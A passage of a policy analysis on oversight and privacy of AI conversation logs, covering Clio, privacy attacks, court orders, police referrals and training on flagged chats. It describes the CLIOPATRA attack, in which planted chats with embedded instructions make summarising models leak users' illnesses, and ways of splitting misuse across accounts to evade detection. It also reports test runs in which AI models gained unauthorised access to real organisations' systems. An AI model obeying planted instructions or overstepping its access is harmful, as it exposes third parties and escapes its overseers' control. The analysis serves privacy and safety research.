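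In OpenAI's system, staff see that the hospital has triggered a high-severity alert in a biological category, and they may restrict its account. The hospital can appeal, but OpenAI cannot check its explanation without seeing at least part of the conversations, so the hospital may have to hand over the material that zero data retention was meant to keep private. If the hospital's confidentiality rules forbid that, it has to appeal without its best evidence.

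As a partial remedy, OpenAI and the hospital could agree in advance on a cleared outside expert who would read the disputed conversations at the hospital and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified. The SWIFT overseers similarly work where the data is. Such a review would cost more than an ordinary appeal, but it would be needed only when a customer disputed a serious restriction and could not share the text.

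The AI company also learns less from wrong flags than before. When its own reviewers read flagged conversations, they can count the mistakes and adjust the classifier. Now the company depends on customers to report errors, and they have more reason to report a false alarm that made them lose access than one they dismissed. If a customer reported the outcome of every flag, without sharing any content, the company could calculate an error rate.

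For employees, the change isn't clearly an improvement. Anthropic's reviewer is a stranger who can at most recommend action against an account, while an employer's security team can get someone dismissed. If a woman used her work account to ask Claude about an operation she needs, that conversation may now be in storage that her employer controls, and the employer decides who may open it. Many employers already monitor work computers, and some would have had a copy anyway. But the businesses negotiated these systems to control their data, which is different from protecting the privacy of the people who type it.

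### Attacks that cross customers

Anthropic introduced its storage rule partly because serious misuse can be spread over many accounts. Separate storage makes those accounts harder to compare. Suppose an attacker steals keys from twelve companies and sends 50 versions of a forbidden prompt through each. Anthropic's software would easily recognise all 600 versions in one place, but it would find only 50 in each company's storage. If the attacker spread the same 600 over 200 companies, it would find only three in each.

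OpenAI would receive a category and severity from each customer whose traffic triggered an alert. Twelve similar alerts in one afternoon might look suspicious, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish them from twelve unrelated incidents, because category and severity don't show whether the prompts share any wording. If each customer's fragment was too small to trigger an alert, OpenAI would receive nothing.

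The cloud arrangements divide the data further. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for Claude on their managed services, and the traffic stays with them. An attacker who used both clouds and Anthropic's own platform would therefore leave traces with three operators. Leaving phone records with the telephone companies caused a related problem for the NSA, because no single organisation could check the whole chain.

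Software could compare customers' traffic without collecting their conversations in one place. For example, it could compute a short code from each suspicious prompt and look for the same code in other customers' traffic, although an attacker could defeat the simplest version by varying the wording. Any such method requires the AI company to keep something derived from customers' content. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

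Neither company's announcement explains what its system retains about one customer when it examines another, which is a serious omission. Customers should know what the system retains, if anything, and for how long. A system that retained nothing would not give the companies everything they said they needed.

### Who checks the companies' claims

Customers can check some things themselves. They can inspect the storage, see which accounts have permission to open it, and read their cloud provider's log of key use. Those on Anthropic's Access Transparency programme can verify that nobody has altered the entries they received.

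Customers can't see what the safety software does with a conversation once it has decrypted it. The software must read the text to monitor it, so encryption protects the data in storage but not while the software is reading it. Customers have to trust that the software sends out only the promised alert and that no engineer can make it send more. Gogia thinks that the design is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. That seems right, because security companies have long worked from derived signals, but a customer who gets only the signal can't reconstruct how the software produced it.

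Technical methods could supply some of the missing proof. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses several, including encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor runs software in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot see into. In remote attestation, the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the exact software in that area. A customer could release its encryption key only if the statement matched a version of the software that someone it trusted had inspected. Tetali argues that such mechanisms give stronger guarantees than a policy alone and make safety monitoring possible without routine human access.

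He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, emergencies and software updates. Updates may be the most awkward for a customer. An AI company has to change its classifiers often, because attackers change their methods, and each new version needs a new inspection. If the company can release an update before inspection, the guarantee doesn't cover the new version until someone inspects it, but making the company wait gives new attacks more time to succeed.

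Attestation would also leave the NSA's old problem unsolved, because it can prove that a particular program is running but not that the program does what the company's lawyers have told customers. Someone still has to read the code and compare it with those promises. A white paper helps because outside experts can criticise the design, but it describes the system at one date and cannot show that the running software matches that description.

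Neither company's announcement names an independent body that will do this work. The companies' largest customers are the most likely candidates, since they have security engineers and bring in enough business to demand access. The US banks already helped design Anthropic's system through a joint centre. They could hire an inspector through the same centre to examine each new version of the safety software, and other customers could rely on the results if the banks published them.

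## Machine reading of transcripts: Anthropic's Clio and reviews of agent runs

The new systems for business customers depend on software that reads conversations the AI company's staff cannot see. Anthropic had already used software in a similar way on its consumer traffic, both to study how people use Claude and to look for misuse. The software protects individuals fairly well in the studies, which can report patterns without identifying anyone. Anthropic turns off several of these protections when it investigates misuse, because it then has to identify an account.

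### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations without staff having to read them. Those conversations could include the woman's questions about her father's blood test.

1. A small Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit names, places and other identifying details, so it might write that the user asked for help understanding a relative's medical tests.
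2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. The woman's answer joins others about laboratory results.
3. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each group, but not the conversations, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Software drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
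5. Claude rates how identifying each description is, and the system removes any that reveal private information.

Analysts can then browse the remaining descriptions, from broad themes down to narrow tasks. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Human staff could not have read that much. At this price, cost hardly limits how much a company can examine, so the limits have to come from its rules.

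### What the first tests measured

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, but its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. Some of the harmful categories overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects probably made both the test data and the results worse, but the gap still matters because Clio is supposed to find misuse.

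Claude rated 5,000 real conversations for privacy at several stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, defined as details that could identify a person or a specific group such as a small business. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and Claude rated none of the descriptions of conversation groups as private.

That result depends on how good Claude's judgement is. In a separate test, Claude correctly classified 98% of 1,237 examples. But the team made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. A name is easier to spot than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

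### Planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how much that difference matters by attacking a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They used 100 invented medical chats as targets and mixed each with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. To do this, the attacker planted 49 chats that resembled the target's and contained instructions for the models. If the software grouped them with the target's chat, the group reached the minimum size of 50, and the planted instructions could make the model include the illness in its description of the group.

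With Claude models running the system, the most successful version of the attack identified the illness for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known facts. Another version, which guessed only when a description matched the target, named an illness for 17% of targets and was right every time.

The attack became harder as the number of other chats grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A similar attack recovered API keys from 56 of 100 invented coding chats, though each chat included a request for Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made a leak more likely.

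Across four families of models, the cautious attack extracted the illness from 163 group descriptions, and Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, on the grounds that age and sex are common information and that the descriptions contained no names. So the 2024 finding that no description contained private information is good evidence that Clio removes names, but weak evidence that it hides someone whom an acquaintance could recognise from her age and symptoms.

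Minimum group sizes have a related weakness, because an attacker can supply the other members of the group, but they work better against accidental leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted from conversations, which Clio's are not supposed to do, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting recognisable strings reduced the leaks to zero, but also eliminated 41% of the groups. The deletion software had patterns for the planted strings themselves, which makes the zero less impressive. Mehta's minimum also counted conversations rather than people, so one user with many conversations could have filled a group. Clio avoids this by counting accounts as well.

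### Anthropic's answer

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and began letting outsiders use its results. That August, Anthropic said that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received descriptions of groups of conversations and counts, but not the conversations themselves.

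Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a laboratory at Imperial College London and describes it in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify people from the data Anthropic was about to publish. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

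The audit doesn't contradict the attack, because the auditors worked from finished descriptions and planted nothing. Anthropic considered planting and judged it possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, and planted chats would have to be picked at random and then get past human review. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues included the target's chat every time, so their percentages greatly overstate the danger to any particular person.

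They reply that a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic considers the person who plants chats separately from the dishonest researcher, but they could be the same person. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the conversations came from April and May, so someone close to a study may well have known its questions in time to plant chats. The attack is still difficult, but Anthropic's reasons for dismissing it apply mainly to people with no connection to the study.

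### What a mathematical guarantee costs

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can change the output. Let x be the full set of conversations, x′ the same set with one conversation added or removed, M the system, and E any set of possible outputs. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

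When ε is small, removing any one conversation would barely change how likely the output was, so a reader can learn little about that conversation from the output. δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Urania meets the guarantee by adding random noise to the positions and sizes of the groups and to counts of keywords from a prepared list. A model then writes each description from the keywords alone, so text that an attacker planted never reaches it.

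The noise destroys a lot of detail. At the loosest setting, Urania's descriptions covered 72% of the topics that an ordinary system found. At the strictest, they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which allows an output to be about 55 times as likely with a conversation as without it. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than all of a user's conversations together, so it protects a person much less if she discusses her illness in twenty of them.

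Weak privacy settings may still be useful in practice. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. With Claude models, the attacker's confident guesses were right only 48% of the time, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description.

Differential privacy suits published statistics better than misuse detection because it limits how much a few conversations can affect the output, and a small attack may consist of only a few conversations.

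### From a suspicious group back to an account

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that checks on single conversations missed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were part of a coordinated scheme, and removed them. Clio also exposed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude. Software that looks only for matching text would have missed some of these users.

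The SWIFT agreement bans this kind of search for patterns. The examples show that such searches can work, but they involve spam and breaches of Anthropic's terms, not espionage or weapons. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also kept the number of groups secret, because that number could reveal how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

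Safety searches work under different rules from research:

| | Research | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Yes | No |
| Automated privacy check | Yes | No |
| Link from a group to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and sometimes outsiders | A small number of authorised staff |
| Conversations covered | Consumer plans | Consumer plans and some API traffic |

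According to an Anthropic help page, Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual. That description applies to Clio's use in research. In a safety investigation, designated staff can access the conversations in a suspicious group and then act against the accounts.

Research can also lead to an investigation. When a study finds apparent violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. These results don't include names, but the team could presumably run a safety search on the same subject.

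Mistakes start to affect people when a review moves from groups of conversations to individual accounts. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's groups by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong where the software had put them. At that rate, about 30 conversations in a suspicious group of 1,000 would not clearly belong there. Anthropic also warned its research partners that group titles often overstate harm, partly because Clio's instructions favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. For example, ordinary legal guidance might end up under "uncredentialed legal advice".

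A group's title is therefore weak grounds for opening every account in it. An FBI agent has to record facts about the particular person he searches for. An AI company could similarly require an investigator to find something suspicious in a conversation's summary before opening that conversation. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups, so a person should have the chance to notice a mistake, but only after reading the conversation.

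Clio has also helped innocent users by exposing errors in Anthropic's other classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players calculating a sword's effects. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer, so correcting these errors also shortens the time it holds an applicant's CV. Comparing Clio's results with the classifiers' flags also revealed misuse that the classifiers had missed. They had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of role-plays with few limits on content.

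### Six runs among 141,006

Stored transcripts proved most valuable when Anthropic searched those from its own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for similar events. By the second day of the search, it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

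Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Without the transcripts, the victims might never have known they had a problem to fix.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before the search. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and in August found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A 30-day retention limit would have deleted the April transcripts before the search began. A six-month limit would have kept them but probably not the January one, and a one-year limit would have kept them all.

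These dates also show that storing transcripts achieves little if nobody reads them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If software had checked every transcript within a few days, it might have found the April incidents that month, and 30 days of storage would have been enough. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring to its own cybersecurity tests and asked outside testers to do the same.

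Faster checking would not entirely remove the need for older transcripts. Anthropic searched in July because it had learned from another company's incident what to look for. A company that has deleted its transcripts can't search them again when it learns of a new danger.

Full transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it had relied on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, and concluded that they had mostly believed the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had rerun the models from points in the stored transcripts and examined their internal activity, which it could not have done with only Clio's two-sentence summaries. It then said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

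Even a full transcript can be unreliable evidence. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined were not genuine. Investigators therefore need to compare transcripts with other records, such as network logs.

### Test runs, staff runs and customers' runs

All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests. The three it described in July ran on machines with no access to customer data, in scenarios that were supposed to be fictional. Keeping such transcripts for a year reveals very little about anyone. Anthropic could also discuss giving METR all of them for an independent review without asking any customer's permission.

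A test transcript can still capture real people's data if the run goes wrong. The records of the most serious incident may well include the stolen credentials or some database rows. Anthropic planned to publish only one of the transcripts, lightly edited, and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. A company that finds an outsider's data in a test transcript should restrict access to it, because the reason for relaxed rules no longer applies.

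Employees' use of AI agents falls somewhere in between. In August Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of the internal agent use not already covered. Employees doing company work on company systems can expect some monitoring. But if an agent has access to an employee's email, its transcripts may mention a colleague's sick leave or a complaint about a manager, which reviewers looking for dangerous agent behaviour have no reason to read.

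Customers have the strongest claim to privacy, because their transcripts can hold so much about other people. The 2026 incidents are also weaker evidence for keeping customers' data, because Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models and says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. Under the system Anthropic has announced for business customers, monitoring data would stay in storage the customer controls, and Anthropic's staff could not run such a search themselves.

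Shorter retention for customers can make misuse harder to investigate later. If an API customer's agent had broken into another company's systems in April without triggering a flag, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the transcript by July. The only remaining records might then have been the customer's own, and the customer might have had good reason not to check them.

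## Uses beyond misuse detection: court orders, police and training

Once a company stores conversations to look for misuse, it or others can find other uses for them. In 2025 and 2026, US judges ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted and to give 20 million conversations to news organisations and authors who were suing it. Police requests for user data rose sharply, and Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to report more of its users. Anthropic's privacy policy let the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user had opted out of training.

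Of these uses, only training was entirely the company's own choice. A company can keep a promise not to train on a conversation, but it has to obey court orders. The only sure protection against an outside order is for the company to have already deleted the data, or never to have had access to it.

### Evidence of a crime found by chance

Intelligence agencies have long had rules for handling evidence of crime that they find while looking for something else. Suppose an analyst reading the machine-parts dealer's mail finds an email in which the accountant in Ohio describes how her firm hides income from the tax authorities. This isn't foreign intelligence, but the definition of minimization in US surveillance law makes an exception for evidence of a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. The agency may keep the email and pass it to law enforcement. Without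 that exception, an analyst who came across a planned murder might not be allowed to report it.

The exception would defeat the other rules if agents could search for such evidence whenever they liked. The 2024 ban reduces this risk by barring the FBI from most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The accountant's email might still prompt a tax investigation, although prosecutors could not use it as evidence against her.

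Agencies may therefore share information they come across incidentally, but may not search for it. None of the new uses of AI logs fits this rule exactly.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data", in case the logs contained evidence for the plaintiffs' claims. OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that nothing in the record justified such a sweeping order.

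The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. The Enterprise exemption depended on the judge, who stated it at a hearing two weeks after the order and could have decided otherwise. Customers with zero data retention didn't need her decision, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or outputs to preserve.

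The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. However, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reported that Wang required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved. In October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The period probably starts in April because OpenAI had not yet purged the chats users deleted that month when the order arrived.

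A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to disappear within thirty days, but OpenAI may well still have had it that autumn. A retention limit therefore protects only data that the company has already deleted. A short limit still helps, because it leaves less data that a court can order the company to keep. OpenAI warned that storing deleted chats for longer increased the risk of a breach, according to The Decoder.

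### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read old logs. The Times asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, citing a computer scientist who considered the smaller sample statistically valid. The sample was random and came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business and API customers.

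OpenAI then proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this because other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

Stein relied on three safeguards: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying information, and limiting by court order who could see the material. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he also wrote that users had weaker privacy interests than people whose calls had been secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. That reasoning is fair for the woman who asked about her father's blood test, but not for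 her father, who disclosed nothing to OpenAI. Removing names may not hide him either, as the attack on Clio showed.

Under the agencies' rule, an official reads an item, decides that it is evidence of a crime and passes on that item. Here the plaintiffs receive every conversation in the sample and look for the evidence themselves. OpenAI's proposal was closer to the agencies' rule, but OpenAI was the defendant and would have benefited from any evidence its search missed. A neutral examiner could have run the search, which would have kept most users' conversations from the plaintiffs without letting OpenAI choose the evidence.

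After the ruling, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI and sought access to what might be millions of deleted chats, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Lawyers in other lawsuits may also want user data. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) published instructions for serving it with civil subpoenas and promised to notify affected users where it legally and appropriately could.

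### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The decision was apparently close. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, say that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times that month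 and that employees debated a referral.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, summarises an investigation in which the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If any of those conversations took place after June, they were on the account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. A lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped with them, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed them.

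O'Leary said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

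Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria, but OpenAI did not answer. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time.

### What governments demanded

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI could do this only for messages it still had. Users had written those messages when a stricter standard applied, and OpenAI may have already closed its reviews of many of them.

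The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed it but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

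The province's privacy commissioner, whose office is independent of the government, also wants information about the shooter's conversations. The commissioner is examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. OpenAI did not comply with a first request, and in October it went to court to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). So even a privacy regulator may need access to the logs, which is one drawback of deleting them quickly.

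### When a company calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). An automated system flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation before any referral. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* described the company's earlier standard, an "imminent threat". The new wording is nearly the same, but reviewers can now infer an imminent risk without an explicit plan.

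Anthropic's policy for consumer accounts is broader. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the text before and after 8 July 2026, the new version lets Anthropic share personal data with the police or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, or to detect, prevent or address "fraud or other illegal activity". The harm does not have to be imminent. The old version already permitted disclosures to protect people's health and safety, guard against fraud and assist official investigations, so not all of this is new. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic told users only that it had "added clarity" about sharing data, although the new text names illegal activity in general as a reason.

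Anthropic's clause permits the company to disclose data but does not specify when it will do so. Staff may apply a much stricter standard in practice, but users could not learn that standard from the policy.

The rule on evidence found by chance supports some referrals better than others. If a reviewer opens a conversation about hacking and finds a threat to kill the user's wife, the reviewer has found it by chance during legitimate work, like the analyst reading the dealer's mail. A classifier that scans everyone's conversations for violent plans is searching for evidence of a possible crime. OpenAI can reasonably reply that preventing violence is one of its declared purposes, so a referral isn't a new use of the data. That defence works only if the list of purposes is short. If the list covers all illegal activity, the company can pass on evidence as freely as the agencies can, but without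 the rule that bans them from searching for it.

### The argument over a lower threshold

One argument for reporting more users is that an AI company may be the only one to see a warning. Nobody else could read the conversations that OpenAI's staff debated in June 2025. Few people who plan an attack are likely to give a chatbot a complete plan, so a rule that requires one will miss most of them. A needless police visit also does far less harm than a massacre that a report could have prevented.

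British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the shooting is plausible but unproven. The call would have come about eight months before the attack, and the police might have had no grounds to take lasting action.

On the other side, Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law professor at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Suppose 100,000 users a year trigger a flag for violent content, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. If the company reported them all, the police would receive reports on 9,999 harmless people for every attacker. Those people would include novelists, frightened teenagers and people describing abuse they had suffered. Human reviewers can discard most of these cases, but people disagree about what the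 reviewers should do with the rest.

Reviewers also make mistakes, or at least rely on software that does. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received, or about 11%. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, and people who appeal are more likely than other banned users to have a good case. But a wrong referral to the police can do more harm than the loss of an account, because it can bring armed officers to someone's door. GCHQ's errors similarly led officers to stop innocent people at ports and airports.

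In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) objected to using a law designed for online harms to make companies report more from private chats. People tell chatbots things they would never post in public. If they expect a chatbot to report them, some people with violent thoughts will stop discussing those thoughts with it, which could remove both the warning and the chance to calm them down. How often this would happen is unknown.

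OpenAI's revised criteria seem a reasonable compromise, because they drop the need for an explicit plan but still require a credible and imminent risk. It is harder to judge how many harmless users they would send to the police, since one terrible case shows only that the old criteria could miss an attacker. The recheck that Solomon asked for could provide that number, if OpenAI published how many of the year's flagged accounts it would now refer.

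### When the police ask

The police can also approach a company themselves. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations, but only a subpoena or court order for other data. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without any of these. It notifies the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional.

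The policy also requires each request to identify the accounts concerned and the period it covers. This is a useful limit on searching for crimes, because an officer cannot ask for everyone who has discussed a particular poison. But OpenAI sets this condition, and a court might order something wider, as the copyright case showed. The police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, so the data may be kept past its ordinary deletion date.

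Anthropic likewise requires valid legal process except in emergencies. The figures below come from the companies' half-yearly reports and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

| Company and period | Requests for other data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
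| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. More people were using ChatGPT, and more detectives had presumably learned that suspects confide in it. The totals are still very small for a service of that size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data after 83% of requests for content but only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it does not disclose data just because a request is labeled an emergency. Anthropic had listed no newer report by late July 2026.

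These counts cover only government requests. OpenAI's transparency page gives no figure for cases the company refers to the police on its own initiative. US law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house, and the page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 160 for every government request. If legislators created a similar duty for threats of violence, the company's referrals could also far outnumber police requests.

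### Training on flagged conversations

Training is the most routine new use of logs, and it requires no request from outside the company. Anthropic's consumer policy lets users opt out of model training, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic says it will use these for "model improvement" to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance safety research. Business customers have separate terms.

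The exception used to be narrower. In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it would not train on conversations unless users opted in, reported the material themselves, or had a conversation flagged. Its example for flagged conversations was training models for its own Trust and Safety team. In 2025, Anthropic asked consumers to choose whether to allow training on their chats more generally, and the new terms covered old chats that users resumed. The current exception for flagged conversations is not clearly limited to internal safety tools, since research on AI safety could include work on Claude itself.

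Some exception to the opt-out makes sense because classifiers need examples of real misuse, and attackers would be among the first to opt out if everyone could. But flagged conversations are only suspected misuse. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their CVs, so under this policy a job applicant's CV could become training material even though she had opted out. Wrongly flagged conversations are also particularly useful for training because they can teach a classifier what not to flag. Anthropic could ask those users for permission or write artificial examples based on the mistakes.

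Consumers cannot control whether Anthropic uses their flagged conversations to improve its models, although its summary of the July changes told them that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic’s AI models". Anthropic separates the text from the user's ID before training, but the policy allows it to reconnect them to enforce its terms, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

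An agency that finds evidence of a crime may pass on that evidence for law enforcement. Anthropic's exception covers the whole conversation, including anything about other people, allows several purposes, and has no equivalent of the ban on searching. Anthropic decides how sensitive its classifiers are, so it could obtain more training data by making them flag more conversations, much as the Dutch services kept more data by declaring entire datasets relevant. There is no sign that it has done this. A simple safeguard would be to bar staff who collect training data from setting the threshold for flagging conversations.

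Training on the logs is the company's own choice, so a contract, a regulator or an outside overseer could stop it without deleting the logs. The restriction would have to be in place before training begins, because deleting a log does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic also warns in its policy that users' rights over its training data are limited and complicated to carry out.

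## Which rules worked, and how they would apply to AI logs

The best results came from rules enforced by software or by an outsider who could stop a search. The table compares nine designs. "Strong" means there is direct evidence that the design prevented or caught breaches, and "weak" means other changes could explain the improvement equally well.

| Design | Evidence | Strength | Nearest AI equivalent |
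|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion dates | The Dutch services destroyed some datasets before a deadline but exempted others; MI5 had strict rules and did not apply them | Moderate | A date on which software deletes each conversation |
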